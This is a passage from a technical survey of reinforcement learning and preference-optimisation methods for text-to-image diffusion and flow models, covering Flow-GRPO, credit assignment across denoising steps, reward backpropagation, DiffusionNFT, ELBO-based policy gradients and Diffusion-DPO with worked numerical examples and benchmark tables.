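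Training can use the poor 10-step images because GRPO compares images only with others from the same group, made with the same coarse sampling, so the better ones still stand out. Using 10 steps instead of the usual 40 made training more than four times as fast, but going down to 5 did not reliably save more time. With the noise level a set to 0.1, the reward rose slowly. Values from 0.7 to 1.0 worked about equally well, and much larger values damaged the images so badly that every reward was zero.

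The KL penalty again compares Gaussians of equal spread, and the difference in their means comes from the velocities alone:

KL = (Δ/2) · (σ_t (1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t)² · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

Substituting Liu and colleagues' choice of σ_t simplifies this to

KL = (Δ/2) · (a/2 + 1/a)² · ((1 − t)/t) · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

The factor (1 − t)/t rises from 1/9 at t = 0.9 to 9 at t = 0.1, so the same change in velocity is penalized 81 times as much near the end of generation as near the beginning.

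### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with groups of 24 images per prompt. For GenEval, they computed the reward using an object detector and simple rules. If a prompt asked for four clocks and the image showed three, the reward would be 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, above the 84% they list for GPT-4o.

| GenEval category | Before | After |
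|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Colours bound to the right objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The training prompts came from the same templates as the test prompts, with duplicates removed, and the reward used the benchmark's own detection method. Prompts unlike the training prompts are therefore a better test of what the model learned, and its skill clearly transferred to them. After training with 60 classes of object, it scored 0.90 on 20 other classes, up from 0.64. When trained to count only from two to four, it improved from 0.13 to 0.48 on five and six, though it remained unreliable at those counts. On a different benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, its score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54, though its score for textures fell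 slightly.

In the second task the model had to write a given text on a sign, and accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. This accuracy is an average that gives images partial credit. If the sign should say "OPEN" and one letter is wrong, the image still scores 75%, so the share of flawless signs could be well below 92%. For a third task Liu and colleagues used PickScore, a reward model trained on human choices between images, and the average score on test prompts rose from 21.72 to 23.31.

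DanceGRPO, another 2025 method, also converts the deterministic sampler into a stochastic one. *Neighbor GRPO* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as extending the approach to generating video from text or images. All the samples in a group start from the same noise to help prevent reward hacking. DanceGRPO drops the KL penalty and relies on a clip range of 0.0001 to keep the model from moving too far.

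### Does clipping restrain the model?

Such a narrow range looks like a strict limit, but the mathematics of Gaussian steps makes it uneven. Suppose an update shifts the mean of a step by d standard deviations. For a typical sample from the old model, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

log ρ = d · z − d²/2

where z is a standard Gaussian number. The second term pulls the ratio below 1. With d = 1 only 31% of such samples have a ratio above 1, and with d = 2 only 16% do.

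With clipping, training stops reinforcing a good sample once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε and stops suppressing a bad one once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. If most ratios lie below 1, the upper limit rarely takes effect and the lower one often does. The model can then keep moving towards samples that happened to score well, which clipping was supposed to prevent. The imbalance is negligible for tiny updates and grows as the model moves further from the one that generated the batch.

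A single clip range also restricts some steps more than others. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, d is proportional to √((1 − t)/t) for a given change in velocity, so it is nine times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. The clip therefore allows a much larger change in velocity early in generation, when the image's layout is still undecided, than later. A range suited to the late steps hardly restricts the early ones, and tightening it for the early steps would allow almost no change at the late ones. Rescaling the ratios separately at each step, so that they centre on 1 and have a similar spread, would solve both problems.

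### Which steps deserve the credit?

Flow-GRPO multiplies every step's gradient by the same advantage, that of the finished image. The derivation of DDPO's gradient shows that the final reward is a valid signal for every step on average, because a harmful step lowers the expected final reward. If a later step happens to repair a mistake, training on that trajectory still reinforces the mistake, but such errors average out over enough trajectories, apart from distortions due to normalisation and clipping. Sharing one advantage does add variance, since each step's signal also includes the randomness of all the other steps. Assigning credit to each step more accurately should therefore mainly make training faster, and it should improve the final result mostly where noise or a limited budget was holding training back.

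Steps with equal advantages don't influence training equally, either. Differentiating a step's log-probability with respect to the velocity gives the fresh noise times √Δ · (a/2 + 1/a) · √((1 − t)/t). For the same advantage, the gradient is typically nine times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9, so Flow-GRPO gives the largest gradients to the steps that refine details. TempFlow-GRPO, which Savani and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, weights each step's advantage in proportion to σ_t √Δ. When the steps are equal in size, this happens to cancel the imbalance exactly.

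Savani and colleagues explain why early and late steps do different work. Natural images have most of their energy in coarse patterns, while noise is equally strong at every scale. For a pattern of spatial frequency k, the ratio of signal to noise at time t is

SNR = ((1 − t)/t)² / k^α

with some positive α. Take α = 2 and a coarse pattern with k = 1. It becomes as strong as the noise at t = 0.5, but a pattern ten times as fine does so only at t = 0.09. The early steps therefore settle the composition, and the late ones can only work within it.

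#### Rewarding the improvement at each step

V(x_t) is the average final reward over all the ways generation could continue from x_t, so V(x_{t−1}) − V(x_t) measures how much one step changed the expected reward. Using this difference in place of the final reward would leave the average gradient unchanged and remove most of the noise from other steps, but V has to be estimated. PPO trains a value network to do this. Two recent methods avoid the extra network by finishing the image from x_t without randomness and scoring the result.

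Suppose the completions from four successive states score 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The three steps between them have gains of −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to the total improvement of 0.4.

Savani and colleagues finish each image in five short deterministic steps. They normalise the gains over all the steps and samples in the group together, so that steps with large gains keep their greater weight. When they normalised each step separately, training was slower but ended at a similar reward. All samples in a group share the same starting noise, so any difference between them must come from the steps.

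Their experiments mostly support the prediction that better credit assignment saves training time. With PickScore as the reward and no guidance, their method and Flow-GRPO both finished at 0.60 on GenEval. With guidance, their method scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68. Generation took about 1.8 to 2.4 times as long in each training iteration, but the method needed so many fewer iterations that total training time fell by 20–40%. After 400 GPU-hours of training on the GenEval reward, their method reached 0.87, compared with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. Liu and colleagues eventually reached 0.95 with Flow-GRPO, so the gap shows faster learning rather than a higher final score. Flow-GRPO's training also broke down when the reward came from a large vision-language model, while training with the new method remained stable.

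The same team changed the sampler so that coarse steps no longer leave extra noise. Their update removes just enough old noise to keep the total at the intended strength. In the pixel example, that is 0.15, whereas Flow-GRPO's update gave 0.173. The images are visibly cleaner, which should make their scores more reliable. (Their paper prints Flow-GRPO's correction with the opposite sign, so its calculation overstates how much noise the original update leaves.) Both methods learned faster with the new sampler, and the one with stepwise credit stayed ahead.

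Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, reward the same kind of gain but finish each image with all the remaining steps. This takes 19 GPU-hours for 20 training steps, compared with 11 for one-step completions, but one-step completions made training worse than plain Flow-GRPO. Errors in scoring the blurry one-step estimates can outweigh the benefit of knowing which step helped. Savani and colleagues found similar results with two, five and eight steps, but they did not include one step in that comparison.

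The gains also revealed a fault in how Flow-GRPO explores. With a = 0.7, nearly every sampled trajectory got worse at one of the last steps, probably because the sampler was adding noise too late for the remaining steps to remove it. Group normalisation would still give the least damaging samples a positive advantage, so the model would learn which random damage was mildest. Deng and colleagues therefore tune the noise separately for each step. They raise it while about as many samples improve as get worse, and lower it when the numbers become unbalanced.

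With both changes, PickScore rose from Flow-GRPO's 23.31 to 24.64, GenEval accuracy from 0.95 to 0.97, and text accuracy from 0.92 to 0.95. Each change also improved PickScore when tested separately. The combined PickScore gain of 1.33 is large compared with Flow-GRPO's own gain of 1.59 over the untrained model, so better credit and exploration improved the result here as well as saving time. But DeQA, a separate measure of image quality, was lower than Flow-GRPO's on all three tasks, with the largest drop on GenEval, from 4.01 to 3.83. Deng and colleagues report slight reward hacking in some tasks.

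#### Giving each stage its own goal

*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) changes what the model is rewarded for as generation proceeds. It divides the trajectory into three stages, based on the signal-to-noise ratio and how the similarity between the predicted image and the prompt changes. In the early stage, the model is rewarded for moving away from the starting noise. In the middle stage, it receives the preference reward plus a bonus for large changes in the predicted image, but the bonus becomes a penalty if the change makes the image fit the prompt less well. In the late stage, it is penalised for departing from the image that the original model would have produced.

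Adding this scheme to DDPO cut the time needed to reach a PickScore of 22.2 from 10.41 hours to 6.59. The middle-stage reward alone cut it to 8.95 hours, and adding the early-stage reward cut it to 6.81. The late-stage reward hardly affected the time but improved the match between image and prompt. In another test, Yan and colleagues trained models with several methods until their aesthetic scores were close to 6.0, then compared them on measures not used in training. Their method had a PickScore of 21.56, while DDPO's fell to 20.99, below the original model's 21.29.

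Unlike the gains in the previous methods, these stage rewards don't add up to the final reward. An image can move quickly away from the starting noise without becoming one people like, so the trained model isn't guaranteed to maximise the preference score. It resists overfitting to that score, perhaps partly because only the middle steps are trained to raise it directly.

The two approaches also differ on the early steps. Yan and colleagues withhold the preference reward from them because the image has not yet formed and the link between a step and the final score is weak. Savani and colleagues find the largest gains there and let these gains dominate training. Both observations could be true, because the gains that Savani and colleagues plot are averages of absolute values, which are large whether early steps decide the outcome or the scores of early completions just fluctuate a lot. Testing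 how well an early gain predicts the finished image's score would help distinguish these explanations. The experiments also used different base models and samplers, so their results can't resolve this difference.

### Learning without a noisy sampler

Neighbor GRPO (He et al.) adds no noise to the denoising steps. It builds on the observation that a Gaussian log-probability is, up to a constant, a negative squared distance. Flow-GRPO therefore moves the deterministic step closer to where a noisy sample landed if the sample was good, and farther away if it was bad. Adding noise is only one way to produce such nearby points.

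Their method produces them by varying the start. From one starting noise ε* it makes a group of similar ones,

ε_i = √(1 − σ²) · ε* + σ · δ_i

where each δ_i is fresh noise. The square root keeps the total variance at 1, so each ε_i is a normal starting point for the model. The ordinary deterministic sampler turns each one into an image, and the reward model scores them. The result is a bundle of neighbouring trajectories, some of which lead to better images than others.

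GRPO still needs a probability to form its ratios, so He and colleagues define one. They pick one trajectory as the anchor, recompute its position at time t with the current parameters, and give trajectory i the probability

exp(−‖x_t^(i) − x_t^anchor‖²) / (the sum of the same expression over the whole group)

Suppose a group has three trajectories: the anchor and two others at squared distances of 1 and 2 from it. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second trajectory has a positive advantage, training raises its probability by moving the anchor towards it. If the third has a negative advantage, training moves the anchor away from it.

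One forward and backward pass through the network updates the anchor against the whole group, whereas Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO need one pass for each sample. He and colleagues estimate that this reduces computation in the update phase by up to a factor of 12 for a group of 12. They get that figure by counting passes, and their practical version saves less because it uses several anchors per group. Every image must still be generated and scored, though the deterministic sampler can use more accurate solvers that need fewer steps. They report better images than the stochastic methods after only four hours of training.

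The probabilities in this method are constructed for training. The model never jumps from one trajectory to another, and the softmax does not describe how likely the model is to generate any of them. He and colleagues show that their objective has the form of a policy gradient for this artificial policy, and that the artificial jumps approximately preserve the distribution of noisy images. Their objective is less directly connected to the expected reward than DDPO's, whose step probabilities come from the sampler that generated the images.

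## What are the alternatives to policy gradients over denoising steps?

DDPO and Flow-GRPO need random denoising steps and a record of the trajectory. Reward-weighted regression, the baseline that DDPO beat, uses only finished images and the ordinary denoising loss.

### Retraining on the best samples

The model generates a batch of images and a reward function scores them. The model then trains on its own images, with each image's denoising loss multiplied by

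w(x_0, c) = exp(β r(x_0, c)) / Z

Here β multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to 1/β in the earlier formulas, and Z normalises the weights. The cycle can then repeat with the new model. Black and colleagues also tried a cruder version that keeps only the images above a reward threshold, and it did about as well.

The exponential comes from the solution to the KL-penalised objective, which is the old model reweighted by exp(reward). Fitting a model to the weighted images by maximum likelihood would approximate that solution. But the denoising loss is only a bound on the likelihood, so Black and colleagues conclude that the method optimises the reward "only very approximately". With unlimited images and a perfect network this would not matter, because the best noise predictions for the weighted images are exactly those of the reweighted distribution. Real batches are finite, though, and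 weighting reduces the number of images that effectively contribute. Suppose four images have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and each is weighted by exp(β × reward). With β = 1, their shares of the total weight are 34%, 25%, 23% and 17%, so the worst image still counts half as much as the best. With β = 10, the best image gets 94% of the weight, so the model trains on little more than one image.

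The weights are never negative, so the method can't push the model away from a bad image. It also works only if some of the samples are good, a limitation Ma and colleagues note for filtering.

*ImageReward* (2023) tests these methods with human raters on 466 prompts from real users. Images from a reward-weighted model beat those from the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 in only 39.5% of comparisons, so the training had made the model worse. RAFT, which repeatedly filters and retrains, won 49.9% after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. ReFL, a rival method, won 58.8%, but its developers also ran the test.

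### Sending the reward's gradient through the sampler

A policy gradient uses only one number from each image, its score. But most reward models are neural networks, so the score can be differentiated with respect to the image. For a 512 × 512 colour image, this gives 786,432 derivatives, each measuring how much the score would change if one colour value changed slightly. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp use these derivatives to train the generator.

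Write one deterministic denoising step as x_{t−1} = f_θ(x_t, t). The parameters θ affect the final image through every step, so the chain rule gives a sum over steps:

∇_θ r(x_0) = Σ_t (∂r/∂x_0) · J_1 · J_2 ⋯ J_{t−1} · ∂f_θ(x_t, t)/∂θ, where J_s = ∂x_{s−1}/∂x_s

The last factor is the direct effect of the parameters on step t. The J factors carry this effect through the later steps to the finished image. The final step (t = 1) has no J factors, and the first of 50 steps has 49. If each J factor enlarged a change by 10%, their product would enlarge it more than a hundredfold.

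Backpropagation also needs the network's internal values from every step. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this would take about 1 terabyte of GPU memory for a single image on Stable Diffusion, compared with 20 gigabytes for ordinary training. Its method, AlignProp, trains small add-on matrices (LoRA) with 800,000 parameters instead of the model's 800 million, which halves the memory. It then stores only some of the internal values and recomputes the others when needed, which reduces the total to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubles the computation per training step.

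#### How far back should the gradient go?

Even with enough memory, going all the way back works badly. When Prabhudesai and colleagues did so, the model was producing the same image for every prompt within two epochs. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, found that the gradients exploded as they included more steps. Clipping the gradients helped but did not close the gap to shorter chains. All three methods therefore cut the chain:

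- ReFL runs the sampler without gradients to a random point in the last 10 of 40 steps. It then jumps straight to the network's estimate of the clean image, scores that, and backpropagates through the one jump. It also keeps training on real captioned images to slow overfitting.
- DRaFT finishes the image normally and backpropagates through the last K steps.
- AlignProp does the same but draws K at random between 0 and 50 for each update.

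ReFL's jump to an estimated final image works only once that estimate is good enough to score. In *ImageReward*'s tests, scores were uniformly low for the first 15 steps and reliably separated good images from bad only after step 30. The estimate is an average of the possible finished images, so its score generally differs from their average score. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, call the same shortcut biased when used to steer sampling.

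The three groups disagree about how well it works to train through only the last denoising step (K = 1). *ImageReward* reports that this was very unstable. Clark and colleagues found that it gave the best reward for the computation used and slightly beat ReFL. In tests by Prabhudesai and colleagues, K = 1 scored 2.91 on HPSv2, a preference model, compared with 3.14 for K = 10 and 3.30 for random K. The groups used different training settings, which may explain the disagreement.

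K = 1 works even though the last step can only touch up an almost finished image, because the same parameters serve every step. Clark and colleagues switched their trained matrices on for only part of the sampling process and found that training through the last step had also changed the earlier ones. They also made K = 1 about twice as efficient with a variant called DRaFT-LV, which adds a little noise to the finished image, denoises it again, and averages the resulting gradients. This takes about 10% more computation.

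#### Fast, where the reward has a slope

Clark and colleagues maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. They compared against corrected DDPO results, which reach a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward evaluations, because the original experiments had a bug. With the same four GPUs, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 score that took DDPO about 23 hours. People preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's 82% of the time for quality and 64% for agreement with the prompt. But training with gradients also finds a reward model's flaws efficiently. When Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score, the images improved at first and then became nearly identical.

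All of this requires a reward with a usable gradient. As *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes, a person's preference has no derivative, but a network trained to predict it does. Other rewards need a differentiable substitute. For file size, Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of JPEG compression and penalised the squared difference between an image and its compressed copy. To remove books from pictures, Prabhudesai and colleagues used one minus an object detector's confidence that a book was present. A rule that counts objects, like GenEval's, is harder to handle because almost any small change to the pixels leaves the count the same, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

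Text also has this problem inside the sampler. Suppose a language model gives "asleep" a probability of 0.60 and "awake" 0.40, and the draw picks "asleep". If training raises the 0.60 to 0.61, the same draw still picks "asleep", and the reward does not change. For a few draws near the boundary, the word changes and the reward jumps. Neither case gives a useful derivative. Policy gradients work on text because the average reward does change smoothly with the probabilities. One could pass a weighted blend of the two word vectors to the reward model, but that model was trained on real words, so its score for a blend may mean little. Prabhudesai and colleagues left diffusion language models to future work.

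### Contrasting better and worse images

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains with the forward process, which adds noise to a finished image. This process is the same whichever sampler is used, and it takes almost no computation. Once an image has been scored, the method discards its sampling trajectory. It then draws a new time t and new noise ε, and forms the noisy image x_t and its target velocity v = ε − x_0 as in pretraining. The sampler can be deterministic, and the reward need not be differentiable.

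The score enters as a number between 0 and 1:

r = ½ + ½ · clip((raw reward − group mean)/Z, −1, 1)

An average image gets 0.5. The loss then compares the target with two mixtures of the current model v_θ and the model that generated the images, v_old:

r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

v⁺ = (1 − β) v_old + β v_θ and v⁻ = (1 + β) v_old − β v_θ

If v_θ moves away from v_old in some direction, v⁺ moves the same way and v⁻ moves the opposite way. Fitting v⁻ to a bad image therefore drives v_θ away from it. Expanding the squares makes this plain. With δ = v_θ − v_old and e = v − v_old, the loss is, up to a constant,

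β²‖δ‖² − 2β(2r − 1) δ · e

The factor 2r − 1 is a clipped advantage, positive for good images and negative for bad ones. The second term moves the model towards the velocities of good images and away from those of bad ones, while the first keeps it near the old model.

The pixel in the earlier example has value 0.5 at t = 0.25, and its old velocity of −1.2 implies a clean value of 0.80. Two images could have produced this pixel, a good one with r = 0.9 and velocity −1.4 (clean value 0.85) and a bad one with r = 0.1 and velocity −1.0 (clean value 0.75). With β = 1, the best change in velocity is the average of 0.8 × (−0.2) and −0.8 × 0.2, or −0.16. The new velocity of −1.36 implies a clean value of 0.84. With β = 0.1, the best change would be ten times as large, which would move the clean value well past that of the good image. Zheng and colleagues found β values near 1 stable and used 0.1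 when they wanted the reward to rise faster.

Without the negative half of the loss, rewards collapsed almost immediately. This was worse than the slow progress Black and colleagues saw with reward-weighted regression. It also differs from language models, which Zheng and colleagues note can learn quite well from good samples alone. The method is also sensitive to how quickly v_old follows v_θ. Copying the parameters of v_θ to v_old after every round gave fast early progress and then a collapse, so Zheng and colleagues update v_old as a moving average.

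In four direct comparisons, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations without guidance, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. A single model that Zheng and colleagues trained on five rewards in stages scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on writing text and 23.80 on PickScore. Flow-GRPO used a separate model for each task, and the one trained for PickScore fell to 0.54 on GenEval. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the contrast to generators that learn average velocities.

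### An ELBO as the likelihood

Freshly noised images can also supply the probability that a policy gradient needs. For a flow matching model the ELBO gives, up to a constant,

log π_θ(x_0 | c) ≈ −E[w(t) · ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − v‖²]

where w(t) sets the weight of each noise level. Evaluating the old and new models on the same noisy image gives a likelihood ratio of exp(w(t)(‖v_old − v‖² − ‖v_θ − v‖²)). In the pixel example with w = 1, changing the velocity from −1.2 to −1.3 gives a ratio of 1.03 for the good image and 0.95 for the bad one.

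DiffusionNFT, which Zheng and colleagues describe as likelihood-free, is closely related to the policy gradient. At the start of a batch, when v_θ = v_old, the policy gradient pushes the velocity in the direction A · e and DiffusionNFT pushes it in the direction (2r − 1) · e. These updates are the same, leaving aside the KL penalty and differences in scaling. The methods differ only once the model moves away from v_old, because they limit that movement in different ways.

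#### Does the loss matter, or the likelihood?

Choi and colleagues set out to separate three choices that earlier comparisons had mixed together: the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampler. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with four losses, all with a KL penalty towards the reference model:

- A plain policy gradient multiplies the likelihood ratio by the reward minus the group mean, without clipping or division by the standard deviation.
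- A proximal version adds a penalty for moving away from the model that generated the batch.
- Advantage regression fits the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the advantage by least squares.
- GRPO keeps its usual clipping and normalisation.

They prove that the first three share the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. The GenEval scores after training were:

| Loss | Step probabilities, stochastic sampler | ELBO, stochastic sampler | ELBO, deterministic sampler |
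|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 0.92 (0.95 with guidance) | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Proximal policy gradient | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Advantage regression | – | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GRPO | – | – | 0.94 |

With the ELBO and deterministic sampling, the loss hardly mattered. Three repeated runs of the proximal and regression losses averaged 0.95 and 0.96, so the small gaps in the last column may be noise. Choi and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimate matters far more than the loss. The table supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Under stochastic sampling, the losses spread from 0.90 to 0.96, and only the plain policy gradient was run with both kinds of estimate. In that comparison, the ELBO version finished slightly lower.

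The stronger evidence for the ELBO is speed. With deterministic sampling, it reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in about 90 GPU-hours, 4.68 times faster than Flow-GRPO, which took 423. With stochastic sampling, it was only 1.24 times faster, at about 340 GPU-hours. Both samplers needed a similar number of training prompts, but the stochastic one needed 40 steps per image for stable results, while the deterministic one needed 10. Most of the 4.68-fold speedup therefore depends on deterministic sampling, which can't be used with step probabilities. But the 1.24-fold speedup understates how much the ELBO improves learning per prompt, because Flow-GRPO used only 20 network passes per image (10 steps, doubled by guidance), half as many as the ELBO with stochastic sampling.

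Deriving the ELBO gives the weighting w(t) = (1 − t)/t, which puts most weight on nearly clean images, but the versions that used it trained poorly. A constant weight worked well, as did rescaling each error by its own size. Zheng and colleagues also saw training collapse when they favoured nearly clean images. A good training signal therefore need not be a faithful estimate of the likelihood. Ho and colleagues similarly got better images from a simplified loss than from the true bound. More accurate estimates also helped little, since one random noise level per estimate did as well as an average over all noise levels.

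Using an ELBO does not guarantee a good result either. Choi and colleagues also tested AWM, an earlier method that puts a constant-weight ELBO into a GRPO-style loss, and it reached only 0.89. DiffusionNFT scored 0.95 in their experiments but used about twice as much computation as their own method. Their method also worked on a larger model, FLUX.1-Dev, raising its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.93. They have not yet tested it on video or text.

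### Matching the method to the reward

For a learned preference or aesthetic score, reward gradients are the natural first choice when computing time is limited. They can help even if every current sample scores badly, as long as the score's gradient isn't zero, whereas methods that compare samples get no training signal from a group with equal scores. Reward gradients also need the closest monitoring for overfitting. Clark and colleagues protected against it best by scaling down the trained matrices after training.

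When the reward is an object count, a spelling check or a score from an outside model that returns nothing else, DiffusionNFT or an ELBO-based policy gradient is the better choice. Step-level policy gradients can also use these rewards, but they took longer on the image tasks above. The choice is less clear for learned rewards, because Zheng et al. and Choi et al. compared their methods mainly with other reinforcement learning methods and not with reward gradients.

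Reward-weighted regression is still useful when people have rated a fixed set of images and nobody will rate new ones. It can learn from those ratings in a single round, without querying a reward model during training.

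## Can an image model learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected images?

*Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace, Dang and colleagues, 2024) adapts DPO to image generators. Its method, Diffusion-DPO, trains on stored pairs of images and needs no reward model, fresh samples or recorded trajectories. Unlike reward-weighted regression, which can also learn from a fixed set of rated images, DPO can push a model away from bad images because its loss compares a preferred output with a rejected one.

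### From trajectories to denoising errors

DPO requires the log-probability of each finished image, which a diffusion model can't compute. Wallace and colleagues instead use the whole trajectory from x_T to x_0, whose probability is a product of known Gaussians. *InPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as spreading an image's reward over all the denoising paths that could have led to it.

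The KL penalty now compares trajectories as well. This divergence is at least as large as the one between finished images, as in DPOK, so the penalty errs on the strict side. The rest follows the derivation for language models, and the normalising constant cancels as before. With w for the winner, l for the loser and the prompt omitted, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(β · E[log(p_θ(x^w_0, …, x^w_T) / p_ref(x^w_0, …, x^w_T)) − log(p_θ(x^l_0, …, x^l_T) / p_ref(x^l_0, …, x^l_T))])

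The average runs over the model's own trajectories that end in these two images.

Each logarithm is a sum over T steps, which equals T times the average over a random step t. The function −log σ is convex, so its value at an average is never larger than the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). Moving the average over t and x_t outside the function therefore gives an upper bound:

loss ≤ E[−log σ(βT · (D^w − D^l))]

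where D^w is the average of log(p_θ(x^w_{t−1} | x^w_t) / p_ref(x^w_{t−1} | x^w_t)) over x^w_{t−1}, and D^l is the same for the loser. Training can now use one random step at a time. The bound can be loose, though. If the terms for two steps are 2 and −2, their average is 0 and the loss is 0.69, but the average of the two separate losses is 1.13.

The noisy images should still come from trajectories that end in the given image, but these trajectories are hard to sample. Wallace and colleagues instead use the forward process, adding noise to the finished image as in pretraining. Because this is an approximation, the resulting loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the original loss. The approximation is exact under the same condition that makes the ELBO exact.

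Forward noising also makes D^w easy to compute. Given x_0 and x_t, the forward process has a known Gaussian q for x_{t−1}, and D^w becomes KL(q ‖ p_ref) − KL(q ‖ p_θ). The mean of q contains the true noise ε where the model's mean contains its prediction. Each divergence is therefore a weight times the squared prediction error e_θ(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². The weight depends on t, but in practice it is usually a constant. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) justifies this by treating a ratio of noise variances at neighbouring steps as 1. With β, T and the weight combined into one number B, the final loss is

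L = −E[log σ(−B · {[e_θ(x^w) − e_ref(x^w)] − [e_θ(x^l) − e_ref(x^l)]})]

Each update takes four forward passes, because the model being trained and the reference model each process noisy versions of both the preferred and the rejected image. Training aims to make the model's denoising improve on the reference's more for the preferred image than for the rejected one.

### Training on Pick-a-Pic

Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of web application users' preferences between two images. Excluding ties, which make up about 12%, the dataset contains 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. The images came from a beta version of SDXL and Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

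Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, follow Wallace and colleagues in setting β to 3,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5,000 for SDXL. Such large values make sense because β multiplies very small differences between errors. Jiang and colleagues also tested the released Diffusion-DPO models with six automatic scorers on two sets of prompts. On average, the trained SDXL beat the original on 65.2% of prompts, and the trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat its original on 63.8%.

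Training on the winners alone, with the ordinary denoising loss, is a useful comparison. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, report these scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts:

| Training | SD 1.5: PickScore | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.66 | −0.15 | 22.03 | 0.51 |
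| Winners only | 21.24 | 0.50 | 22.24 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.06 | 0.08 | 22.56 | 0.76 |

The rejected images help SDXL, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 does better without them. Most Pick-a-Pic images are probably better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's own images but no better than SDXL's. This likely explains the difference, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 can gain a lot by imitating the preferred images, while SDXL has to learn from the contrast within each pair. Large gains on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are therefore weak evidence that a preference loss is a good one.

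### A lower loss with a worse winner

Suppose B is 2,500 and the reference model has an error of 0.1002 on the winner and 0.1499 on the loser. Two different updates could give the following results:

| | Reference model | Winner improves | Both get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the winner | 0.1002 | 0.1000 | 0.1005 |
| Error on the loser | 0.1499 | 0.1500 | 0.1505 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.387 | 0.387 |

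In the first update, the error on the preferred image falls by 0.0002 and the error on the rejected image rises by 0.0001. In the second, both errors rise, by 0.0003 and 0.0006 respectively. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, which is −0.0003 in both updates. Multiplying by −2,500 gives 0.75, so the loss is −log σ(0.75) = 0.387 both times. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that the model has become better at producing the images people preferred.

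The second kind of update may well be easier to find. The loser's error can rise without limit, but the winner's can fall only so far, because many combinations of image and noise give the same noisy image, and even a perfect network can't determine which combination produced it. Two images for the same prompt also have much in common, so a change that worsens the predictions for one will often worsen them for the other.

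*Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shrinks the loser's part of the update to keep the winner's error from rising. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the winner's and loser's errors, and let λ scale the loser's gradient. A small step in the direction −(g_w − λg_l) changes the winner's error in proportion to −(‖g_w‖² − λ g_w · g_l), so the error doesn't rise if λ g_w · g_l is at most ‖g_w‖². If ‖g_w‖² = 1 and g_w · g_l = 1.5, λ can be at most two-thirds. This protection holds only to first order, and it weakens when the loss surface is strongly curved or the estimate of the gradients' alignment is noisy.

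#### Judging each image separately

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) presents Diffusion-KTO, which needs only a like or a dislike for each image. Let s be the reference model's error on an image minus the trained model's error. Training maximises σ(Bs − Q) for liked images and σ(Q − Bs) for disliked ones. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) describes Q as a non-negative estimate of a KL term, which centres the reward and stabilises training.

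With Q = 0, the update that improves the winner has utilities of 0.62 for the winner and 0.56 for the loser, a total of 1.18. The update that makes both worse has utilities of 0.32 and 0.82, a total of 1.14. Diffusion-KTO gives the first update a slightly higher score because the sigmoid flattens out, which limits the benefit of making the loser even worse. Human judges preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 75% of comparisons and to those of Diffusion-DPO in 69%. Single ratings are also easier to collect because they don't require showing the same person two images for one prompt.

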